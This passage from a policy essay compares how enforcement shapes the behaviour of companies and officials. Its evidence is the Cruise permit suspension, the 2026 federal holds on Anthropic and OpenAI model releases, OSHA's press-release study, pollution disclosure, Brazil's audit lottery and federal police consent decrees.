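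On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, effective immediately. In an order that the San Francisco broadcaster KQED obtained, the DMV accused Cruise of having "failed to disclose" the attempt to pull over, which had increased the risk of further injury. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresenting safety information among the legal grounds. A second state regulator then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Cruise said it would stop its driverless service in the city the same day.

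That second ground matters for audits generally, because a regulator that relies on a company's own account of an accident can be misled about the fault itself. A fine for one incomplete report might harm the company less than an honest report would. Cruise risked losing its whole driverless business in the state, and if the DMV's account is right, even that threat did not make it disclose the manoeuvre. But other permit holders had good reason to be more careful afterwards.

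Cruise quickly repaired the software, recalling all 950 of its cars in November 2023 so that they would stay still after a similar collision. But the suspension had no set length, and repairing one manoeuvre did not restore the regulator's trust. Cruise never went back to carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, blaming growing competition and the cost of expanding. The long suspension can only have made both problems worse, since Waymo, the other company with permission, had kept its permits.

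The crash was also major news, so the DMV's order was not the only pressure on Cruise. But criticism of driverless cars had been growing in San Francisco for months, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road until the day of the suspension.

### Two AI models withdrawn and one held back

American law did not require a licence for AI models in June 2026, but the federal government found other ways to block them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of American technology to foreigners, to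 make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A ban on foreign users can easily become a ban on everyone, because an online service may be unable to reliably check its customers' nationality. Export controls therefore gave the government something close to the power to suspend a licence, although Congress had not created a licensing system for AI models.

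OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This was closer to a restricted permit than a suspension, because OpenAI could still supply some customers. A limited release can also give a developer time to find faults before millions of people use the model.

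Both companies obeyed quickly, which is good evidence that a hold can stop a release but much weaker evidence that it can get a fault repaired. The Brennan Center says the executive order was aimed at cybersecurity risks, but a general worry about what a model might help hackers do is not an audit finding. To count the holds as remediation, one would need to know which fault the government had identified, what the developer changed and whether anyone tested the model again. Access might have returned on 1 July because Anthropic had made the models safer, because it had agreed to control who used them, or because officials had changed their minds. In the Cruise case, by contrast, the DMV named the manoeuvre it objected to, so an outsider could check whether the recall addressed it.

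### Objections to suspending a licence

One objection is that a suspension can be too severe to use, and the DMV's treatment of Tesla partly supports this. Tesla, which employed more than 33,000 people at its factory and showrooms in the state, warned of major consequences for the state's economy. The DMV permanently stayed the part of the penalty that would have closed the factory. If companies expect an authority to back down, even a $600 million suspension adds little pressure, just as Europe's privacy fines add little because they are rarely imposed.

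But a narrow suspension is easier to impose, which makes the threat of one more credible. The DMV limited Tesla's penalty to sales, set a date, and told the company exactly how to prevent it. It let Cruise keep testing cars with a safety driver on board. The first release of GPT-5.6 had a similar advantage over the complete withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because at least some customers could use the model.

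Unpublished standards are a more serious problem, in my judgement of the record the most damaging one for the AI holds.

The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back but did not make them public, Courthouse News reported. The federal framework is even more obscure. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials were still withholding it.

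A suspension loses much of its effect on other companies when the standard behind it is secret. A carmaker that read the Tesla decision could check its own advertising right away, but a frontier developer that cannot see the framework has to guess what would get its next model held. Publishing a model's exact weakness could help attackers, which is a reason to withhold particular test results but not the standard a model has to meet.

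An authority might also impose or lift a suspension for political reasons. Musk had feuded with California's leaders for years, so a sceptic could suspect the DMV's motives. The best answer to that suspicion is that a judge heard evidence for five days and gave written reasons, and Tesla could challenge the result in court. The process for the June holds was much faster and left more to officials' discretion. Officials were also under strong pressure to relent, since restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors, as Stratfor warned. None of this shows that politics decided when Anthropic's models returned, but without published reasons it is difficult to rule out.

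Acting quickly can conflict with fair procedure. Tesla got a full hearing and kept the disputed name for more than four years, while Cruise lost its permits at once and had to argue afterwards. When a danger could injure someone tomorrow, the Cruise order seems the better model, provided that the authority states its grounds the same day, a judge can review them within weeks, and the authority publishes what the company changed before lifting the suspension. Members of Congress have proposed giving a federal regulator the power to block dangerous AI models, and the same law could include these conditions.

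## Workplace safety and factory pollution: fines compared with publicity

Workplace safety offers better evidence than the Tesla and Meta cases, because nobody can test how either company would have acted without the fine or the press coverage. Safety inspectors visit tens of thousands of sites a year and record what they find, so researchers can compare large groups of similar workplaces that faced different pressures. Pollution regulators keep comparable records of what factories release.

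The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main American safety inspector, is a federal agency that covers a little over half the states. Its fines alone put very little pressure on employers. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected 75,000 of about 8 million workplaces, and the average federal inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to roughly $4,600 in penalties. The expected fine for a randomly chosen workplace was therefore about $43 a year. Dangerous workplaces face more inspections and larger fines, but few safety repairs are cheap enough for an expected fine this small to persuade an employer to make them.

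### Press releases above a $40,000 cutoff

In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The release named the employer, described the violations and gave the penalty. OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

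Johnson, whose study appeared in its final form in 2020, compared employers with penalties just above OSHA's cutoff for press releases with employers just below it. An employer fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000 have probably been about equally careless and pay almost the same, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the first. Comparing the named employers with all the others would be misleading, because OSHA named only the worst. About 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff.

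This design, called a regression discontinuity, works only if nobody can choose which side of the cutoff a fine falls on. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine of $39,999, and fines do not bunch just below the cutoff. Employers on either side had similar inspection records. When Johnson repeated the analysis with invented cutoffs at other amounts, the effect disappeared.

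The main outcome was the number of violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, over the next three years. The calculation has two steps:

1. Neighbours of an employer fined just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of one fined just below it, who averaged 2.29.
2. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so if the releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7 violations.

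That is a fall of 73%. The effect was smaller over wider areas, as the final estimates in Johnson's appendix show:

| Workplaces in the same sector within | Fall in violations per inspection after a release | Average without a release | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73 |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37 |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37 |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30 |

The 73% figure has been widely reported in the press, but it is imprecise. Its standard error implies a plausible reduction of anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations, and the upper end is more than the neighbours had to begin with. There is good evidence that the releases worked, but the size of their effect is much less certain.

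The effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even nearby. Serious accidents also seem to have become rarer. In the 2017 draft of the study, neighbours of employers fined just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers. This evidence comes close to the fourth grade described in the first section, a lasting benefit to the people at risk.

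Most of this is general deterrence, since the neighbours had not appeared in the press release. The evidence on the named workplaces is weaker. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those fined just below it. When Johnson left out inspections triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents, only 254 inspections remained, and the difference shrank to 0.64, which could easily have been chance.

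Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted the result. He told Safety+Health magazine that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The cutoff design largely addresses this, because any other cause would also have to change abruptly at $40,000. His stronger objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty never gets a press release, so the policy misses some workplaces that may be badly run.

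### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

The study's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson explained the arithmetic to Safety+Health. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and the release lowers violations there by about 30%. An earlier study had found that an inspection lowers violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. So one release does as much as

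311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections

The published figure of 210 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. Across the plausible range for the true effect within 50 kilometres, the same formula gives anywhere from about 50 to about 340 inspections. The 2017 draft gave a figure of "at least 40" because it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres.

The comparison also favours the press release, because it counts an inspection's effect only on the inspected workplace. Neighbouring workplaces may also improve a little if they hear about an inspection without a press release. On the other hand, the formula leaves out workplaces that OSHA never inspected during the three years, and those may have improved after their managers read the news.

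Even if the figure of 210 is exactly right, OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because every release described an inspection that had already ended in a large penalty. Employers on both sides of the cutoff had been inspected and fined, so the study measures what publicity adds to a penalty. It cannot show what would have happened if OSHA had published its findings without fining anyone, which was roughly the National Transportation Safety Board's position when it criticised Tesla.

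### Unions, local newspapers and tips to the regulator

Press releases had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Within 10 kilometres of a named employer, violations per inspection fell by 1.77, from an average of 2.37, in counties with many unionised workplaces, but did not fall in counties with few. The result was similar when Johnson compared states with and without laws that weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues while keeping the benefits of a union contract.

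Johnson's explanation is that workers who read about a dangerous employer can demand safer conditions or higher pay, or leave, but only if they have some bargaining power. Managers nearby would rather fix a hazard than face the same demands. The effect did not depend on whether a particular workplace had a union, which fits an older finding that non-union employers treat workers better when they fear unionisation. Areas with strong unions differ in other ways, including their politics, so this part of the study is less reliable than the comparison at the cutoff.

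Business customers can react as well. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works. Company lawyers told the former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine, which is easy to believe for a typical fine.

Local newspapers carried the news. Small papers were more likely to cover a press release, and the effect was larger where the main paper was small. Where it served few postcodes, violations at workplaces 5 to 50 kilometres away fell by 1.29 per inspection, compared with 0.42 where it served many. The closure of local papers has probably weakened the policy since.

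Johnson also tested one version of the idea, mentioned in the first section, that such news makes managers expect an inspection. If managers read the releases to learn what OSHA was cracking down on, they should mostly have fixed the kinds of violation described in them. In the final estimates, those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all others fell by the same amount. Because the described violations were rarer to begin with, they fell by 25% and the others by 15%, but this difference is well within the margin of error. Still, the test does not rule out that some managers were reading the releases for clues about enforcement.

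Later work on tips from workers makes the enforcement route look more important. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of more than a million tips to OSHA. They studied 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023. For each release, they compared an industry in counties with a release to the same industry in counties of the same state where a violation had led to a fine below the cutoff.

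Tips rose by about 15% after a release, but only when the news media covered it. The increase was concentrated where the release mentioned that workers could report hazards, where unions were strong and where the nearest OSHA office was far away. Tips about the kind of violation in the release rose significantly, while others did not. Workers seem to have learned from the news what counted as a violation and that OSHA would act on it.

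OSHA responded with 14% more inspections triggered by tips, and violations and penalties rose by 21%. In the rule from the first section, the publicity raised both p, the chance of a sanction, and R, the reputational loss. The totals are modest. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the 554 releases led to about 400 more tips, 172 more inspections and $1.89 million more in fines within six months, and to 144 fewer injuries in the longer term. That is roughly one more inspection for every three releases and one fewer injury for every four. The rise in tips disappeared after about six months, while Johnson found improvements lasting three years, so tips can explain only part of the effect.

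The two studies are compatible, although Johnson found fewer violations after a release and Heese and Leonelli found more. Johnson counted violations per inspection, and the decrease held for inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Heese and Leonelli counted total violations, which rise when tips send inspectors to workplaces they would otherwise have missed. A typical employer can become safer while OSHA catches more of the unsafe ones.

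A policy of this kind needs no legislation, so a new administration can stop it at once. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that OSHA's enforcement press releases stopped in early 2017, after Donald Trump first took office. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reports that they stopped again in January 2025 and had still not resumed in February. By the summer of 2026 the agency was naming employers again. OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) lists a Maine pulp mill with fines of more than $700,000 and a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer with proposed fines of $496,000.

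However, OSHA may have fewer large penalties to announce. Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections* reports that OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections between April and September 2025, 21.5% fewer than a year earlier, and found 42% fewer wilful violations, which carry some of the highest fines. If managers notice that inspections have become rarer, press releases may also frighten them less.

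### Inspections with and without penalties

*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) linked injury claims at Pennsylvania manufacturers to the results of OSHA inspections from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24% a year for the next two years, while inspections without a penalty had no such effect. Penalties did not seem to reduce injuries at firms with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

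The Pennsylvania study shows that inspections reduce injuries when they find punishable faults, but it can't fully separate the effect of the fine from that of finding the fault. Inspectors fine employers when they find something wrong, so many inspections without a penalty will have found little to repair, and there is no reason to expect injuries to fall after those. The study therefore doesn't show that a finding without a fine achieves nothing. A fair test would compare employers with the same fault, some fined and some only told about it.

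Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found that some managers responded to inspections by taking safety measures that went beyond the standards. Citations for missing protective equipment did the most to prevent injuries. Fines may have worked partly by getting senior managers to think about safety at all, much as losing a licence does on a larger scale.

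The effect of penalties has also varied a great deal over time, so a regulator should not assume that a penalty that worked in one decade will work in the next. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by about 15% in the earliest years they studied, from 1979, by 8% in 1987–91 and by a negligible 1% in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline but could not settle on one. The Pennsylvania figures suggest that the effect later recovered, and the reasons for that are equally unclear.

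Literature reviews mostly agree that penalties matter, but not on how good the evidence is. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. According to *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, an Institute for Work & Health press release about the review, there is equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not. Other accounts of the review rate the evidence for that second finding as moderate to limited, which seems more accurate given the problem with the comparison.

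The Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013) was much more sceptical, rating the effect of fines as uncertain and the quality of the evidence as low to very low. Cochrane reviews give most weight to randomised trials, and this field has hardly any because few governments will choose at random which employers to inspect or fine.

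The latest review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular country, and the two newest studies put the reduction at only 11%. Several studies in the review found that high penalties improved safety while low ones did not. In others, inspections were more effective when someone also explained the necessary changes to managers, who may want to avoid another fine but not know how.

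Schubert and colleagues also describe American evidence that companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there and more in others. Similarly, Meta made a strong correction to its advertising system for housing ads, which the authority was examining, and a weak one for job ads.

### British Columbia's list of polluters

Fines for pollution can also deter companies that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward's study of American paper mills, discussed in the first section, found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of that fall came from mills other than the one fined, which concluded that the regulator was serious. Inspections and warnings that ended without a fine had no detectable effect.

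This resembles Johnson's result, except that no press campaign was needed. Paper mills are few, large and frequently inspected, so their managers probably hear about fines from others in the industry. The owner of a small roofing business is much less likely to hear that OSHA has fined another roofer unless the local paper reports it. Publicity should therefore help most where there are many companies, inspections are rare and news of a penalty would otherwise travel slowly.

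British Columbia, Canada, used both publicity and prosecution against the same polluters. From July 1990, its environment ministry published a twice-yearly list of companies that were breaking the rules or whose performance worried the ministry, and it continued to prosecute offenders. In *Incentives for Pollution Control*, Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante (2000) studied the pulp and paper mills on the list and estimated separately how their emissions responded to the list and to legal action.

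In the version that Foulon and colleagues published in a journal in 2002, the list had a larger effect on emissions and compliance than the orders, fines and other penalties that the ministry and courts imposed. Taken alone, this is the strongest result in favor of publicity in this field, but they also found that emissions fell significantly when the province adopted stricter standards and higher maximum penalties. They advise policymakers to put clear standards and credible penalties first, and describe disclosure as a strong additional incentive.

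The design is weaker than Johnson's cutoff. The study followed mills that appeared on the list, all in one industry and one province, so it had no comparison group of similar mills that the ministry had decided not to name. The list and the tougher rules also arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. And a mill on the list learned both that the public knew about its pollution and that the ministry, which could prosecute it, was unhappy.

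Share prices suggest that investors connected publicity with fines. In American and Canadian data, share prices react when a regulator releases information about a company's pollution, and large polluters lose the most value. The size of the reaction seems to depend on whether the regulator is willing to enforce the law and whether investors can rank companies.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

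An industry can also try to pressure its own members without a regulator. The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 because the public distrusted chemical companies. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and chemical handling. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalty for members that ignored the codes.

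King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. In later estimates, plants in the programme did no better on average than similar plants outside it. By several measures, their air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for output, rose by 7 to 9% relative to those plants. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so the difference amounted to more than a year's progress.

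Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why a shared reputation gives such a weak incentive. When one chemical plant has an accident, the public blames the whole chemical industry. Suppose a $10 million repair would save the industry $40 million in lost goodwill, spread evenly over ten companies. The repair is worth making for the industry, but the company that pays for it gets back only $4 million, so it leaves the fault alone and hopes the others behave better. The programme also attracts companies that want the good name without the expense, and outsiders cannot easily tell them from the sincere ones.

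Gender Shades, by contrast, reported IBM's results separately, so IBM could not point to an average for all face analysis software. Publicity can reward a company for fixing a problem only if it names the company and gives that company's own result.

The association later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's reply to the research, in which it said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new mandatory security programme. It later required outside certification of members' management systems as well. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. He was criticising the programme, and public pressure may well have done some good without it.

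Some evidence suggests that outside certification helps. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires an audit by an outside certifier. American facilities with the certificate complied better with air pollution law than similar facilities without it. Companies choose whether to seek certification, so the better-run ones may be more likely to apply, although Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this. The certificate also covers a company's procedures and sets no limit on its emissions, the same weakness as in the first audits under Europe's Digital Services Act. A regulator could fine these facilities, so the study cannot show that certification would work on its own.

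### When a bad reputation costs money

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined 478 violations by American companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell when the news came out, but the loss was about as large as the fines, damages and clean-up costs that the companies could expect to pay. That left almost no loss that could be attributed to reputation.

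The British study by Armour and colleagues, described in the first section, also found no reputational loss when the victims were outsiders. It is the more convincing of the two studies on this point because it compares these cases with ones in which firms in the same industry, under the same regulators, harmed customers or investors.

A customer cheated by a bank can move to another bank, and other customers who read about it may follow. Investors who have seen a firm's false accounts will demand a higher return before they trust it again. But people who live downstream of a paper mill have usually never bought anything from it, so they have no business to take away. The mill's customers still get the same paper at the same price after a spill.

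In a hypothetical case, two companies each have a fault that would cost $3 million to repair, and each faces a 20% chance of a $5 million fine. The first company has harmed its customers, so a fine would also bring $45 million in reputational loss, roughly the British ratio. Its expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, so it makes the repair. The second has harmed strangers and would lose only the fine. Its expected loss is 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, so it leaves the fault unrepaired. To put the same pressure on the second company, the authority would have to raise the fine to $50 million, because even making the original fine certain would raise the expected loss to only $5 million.

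Workers fall between customers and strangers, since they deal with the company every day but many cannot easily leave. This fits Johnson's study, in which publicity about dangerous workplaces worked only where unions gave workers a way to penalize the employer. This limit on publicity would be more severe for a catastrophe caused by an AI system, because most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers.

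Share prices do not capture everything that managers care about. An executive may dread a hostile story in her town's newspaper even if investors ignore it, and a company may lose political goodwill years before the loss affects its profits. People with no direct stake also sometimes boycott companies, though such boycotts are hard to sustain. These studies show that the average polluter loses little money through reputation alone, but famous brands may be exceptions.

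### Public and private appeals in China

If strangers have so little power over a polluter, British Columbia's list may have worked because publicity put pressure on the regulator, which then put pressure on the company. A large experiment in China tested this explanation.

China requires its biggest industrial polluters to monitor their emissions continuously and publishes the data, so anyone can see when a factory exceeds its limit. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly divided these factories into groups. When a factory in one group exceeded its limit, citizen volunteers complained publicly on the social media platform Weibo, where the local environmental regulator would see the post. For another group, volunteers complained privately. The volunteers did not complain about factories in a control group.

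Public appeals to the regulator cut later violations by about 62% and lowered emissions. Private appeals led to smaller improvements. Both kinds of complaint concerned violations already visible in official data, so the public posts differed mainly in having an audience.

The researchers then gave some posts extra likes and shares, again at random. Regulators put more effort into the complaints that looked popular. Because the likes changed nothing about the pollution or the law, this is unusually direct evidence that publicity worked at least partly through regulators. Ignoring a popular post is riskier for a local official than ignoring a private message, because the official may have to explain it to superiors. Some factory managers may also have reacted directly to the posts, and the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the improvement came from each route.

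The regulators might have dealt with the most prominent complaints by neglecting other factories. To check, the researchers varied by area the share of factories that received complaints. They found no sign that factories in the control group polluted more where complaints were common, so the complaints seem to have reduced pollution overall.

The experiment also depended on conditions that many audits lack. The factories had numerical limits, the monitors reported breaches within hours, and the official who read the complaint had the power to punish the factory. When a researcher publishes a fault in a hiring tool or chatbot, there is often no agreed limit that the product has broken, and it may be unclear which official, if any, should respond.

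## Brazilian town halls and American police departments

A town hall has no share price, and residents who dislike it cannot easily switch to another. When auditors catch a mayor stealing, the reputational loss comes mainly as lost votes, while prosecutors and judges impose the legal penalty. These two pressures are easier to separate than in a company, because a mayor barred from running again has little to lose with voters but can still be prosecuted.

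### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government created a Comptroller-General's office, the CGU, which soon began auditing how municipalities spent federal money. The CGU chose municipalities by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery in Brasília. Any municipality with up to 500,000 inhabitants was eligible, and a typical draw picked 60. By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

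After each draw, 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in the municipality. They read the accounts and checked in person whether building work existed and services reached people. In Urbano Santos, one school had served no lunches for a year, although the municipality had received the money for them. The CGU published each report online and sent it to federal prosecutors, the federal police, the local courts and the local council, so a mayor could face both a reaction from voters and legal action.

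Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to measure how an audit affects later behaviour. Nobody can count corruption in a place that auditors have not visited, so they compared municipalities drawn from 2006 to 2013 for their first audit with those drawn in the same period that had been audited before. The lottery had determined which municipalities had a previous audit, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

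Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in previously audited municipalities. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not clearly change. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year, and a sample of reports suggested that about 30% of audited funds were diverted. If the money stolen fell by the same percentage as the number of acts, the reduction was worth roughly 15 million × 0.30 × 0.079, or 355,000 reais a year per municipality.

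Avis and colleagues also considered whether mayors had only learned to hide their thefts better. If so, auditors should have found different kinds of corruption, or spending should have moved to areas where theft is harder to detect. Neither happened, though this doesn't completely rule out that mayors got better at hiding theft.

News of the audits also reduced corruption. Each additional audited neighbour lowered corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no detectable effect where there were no local media. When the federal police arrested the mayor of Satubinha in 2010, a political blog reported that the mayor of a neighbouring municipality was seen leaving in a small plane. The comparison group includes mayors who had heard such news, so the 7.9% figure probably understates the programme's effect.

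An audit also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20% from a low base, adding roughly 30 legal actions to 140. Most of the increase came in places with their own judicial district, where the chance rose by 35%. A conviction barred a mayor from office for at least five years, so it could end a political career, just as losing an election could.

### How much came from the courts and how much from voters

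Avis and colleagues divided the effect using a model in which a mayor chooses how much to steal and faces two possible penalties. One is legal action, which is more likely after an audit and more severe the more the mayor steals. The other is losing the next election if voters find out. Brazilian mayors face a two-term limit, so in the model only first-term mayors worry about voters. The researchers estimated each penalty from the difference between first-term and second-term mayors and from how each group responded to nearby audits.

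The economists then switched off one effect at a time:

1. If audits did not raise the chance of legal action, the model predicts more corruption. The difference implies that audits reduce corruption by 13.8% through this route.
2. If audits did not help voters learn about corruption, first-term mayors would steal more. This route accounts for a reduction of 5.3%.
3. The legal share is therefore 13.8 ÷ (13.8 + 5.3), or 72%, and the electoral share is 28%. Voters' replacement of corrupt mayors with better ones adds less than 1%.

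These reductions add up to more than 7.9% because they are measured against a hypothetical country where audits carry no such consequences. The 7.9% is the difference between places with and without a past audit, in a country where any mayor might face one.

The 72% figure depends on several assumptions. The most important here is that "legal" covers every non-electoral cost, including damage to a mayor's reputation among people other than voters, such as colleagues. The share due to courts and police alone could therefore be lower.

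The model also assumes that second-term mayors have nothing to gain from voters, although some later run for higher office. Avis and colleagues estimated how likely each mayor was to run and found no clear sign that those more likely to do so responded more. Mayors in the model judge the risk of an audit by their own experience and, where there are local media, by that of their neighbours. This seems realistic, since the number of lotteries varied from year to year and mayors could not predict it.

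A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some mayors went through two audits in a single term, with no election in between. Corruption in their municipalities was 12.7% lower than in municipalities on their first audit, and second-term mayors did not respond significantly less than first-term ones. But the groups were small, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a larger electoral effect than the model's estimate.

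The threat of an audit can change behavior before anyone is exposed. In an experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In terms of the rule from the first section, the CGU had raised p without changing the penalty.

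### Votes and the timing of exposure

The small electoral share is surprising, because Brazilian voters do punish corrupt mayors. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2007) compared municipalities that the CGU audited shortly before the 2004 election with others audited afterwards. The audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in municipalities with a local radio station. In the 2008 version, they compared places with the same level of reported corruption, so the main difference was whether voters had been able to read the report.

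The two findings are compatible because one concerns votes for the exposed mayor and the other how much mayors steal afterwards. An election comes only once every four years and cannot deter a mayor who is leaving anyway. Voters also have to hear about the audit. In the later model, an audit raises the probability that voters learn how much a mayor has stolen from 1.5% to about 10%.

Exposure worked well in Puerto Rico for a while, then stopped working. Its government has routinely audited municipalities and published the results since the 1950s (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Some reports come out just before an election and others after it. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found much less corruption where the report was due before the vote. Avis and colleagues put the reduction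 at 67%, far larger than any reduction from the Brazilian lottery.

But later audits found no less corruption in those municipalities than elsewhere, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who respond to incentives, not necessarily honest ones. A mayor who avoids corruption because a report is about to come out has little reason to continue after the election.

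Puerto Rico's mayors could foresee their audits and Brazil's could not, and this difference alone might explain much of the contrast in results. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that legal pressure has lasting effects and publicity doesn't. A company that knows the date of its next audit can prepare for it as a Puerto Rican mayor could, whichever penalty it fears, so surprise audits seem worth having under either system.

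### What can follow a federal police investigation

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has had the power to investigate and sue police departments that routinely violate people's rights. An investigation usually follows a notorious incident and takes about a year. Officials review the department's policies, interview officers and residents, and publish their findings. The findings have no legal effect on their own, as Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform* points out, so what happens next depends on the Justice Department. It can:

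- close the case, if it finds no systematic misconduct
- send a "technical assistance letter", which recommends changes that the police are free to ignore
- sign a memorandum of agreement, in which the city promises changes but no judge enforces them
- seek a consent decree, which a judge can enforce, usually with a court-appointed monitor.

Between 1994 and 2017, the Justice Department investigated 69 agencies and settled with 40, half by consent decree and half by memorandum.

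Goh (2020) compared how the number of people killed by police changed after different kinds of intervention. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so she used Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from public records, news reports and volunteers' contributions. Her data for 2000 to 2016 covered more than 900 departments, 36 of which had experienced some federal intervention.

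| Federal action | Change in people killed by police |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Technical assistance letter | 85% more |

At face value, this is strong evidence for backing audit findings with enforcement and having someone check compliance. Goh suggests that police departments saw the letters as a mild reprimand and carried on as before. That could explain why killings did not fall, but not why they nearly doubled.

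The figures are also less certain than they appear, because killings are rare and the 36 departments were divided among several kinds of intervention, leaving few in each. In a department whose officers kill two people a year, an 85% increase is fewer than two extra deaths a year. There was also little evidence that decrees written specifically to limit the use of force reduced killings, although they should have reduced them most.

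### Departments that started out worse

The Justice Department investigates police departments with serious problems rather than choosing them by lottery, and it usually reserves decrees for the worst. A department under a decree may therefore still kill more people than an average one, even if the decree has helped a great deal. Goh's method partly deals with this by following each department over time.

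But following departments over time can overstate a decree's effect. Suppose a department's officers kill ten people in an average year and 14 in a bad one, and federal investigators come in after the bad year. If the number then returns to ten, killings have fallen by 29% without any reform. Several years of earlier data reduce this problem, but they don't remove it if the department had been getting worse for some time.

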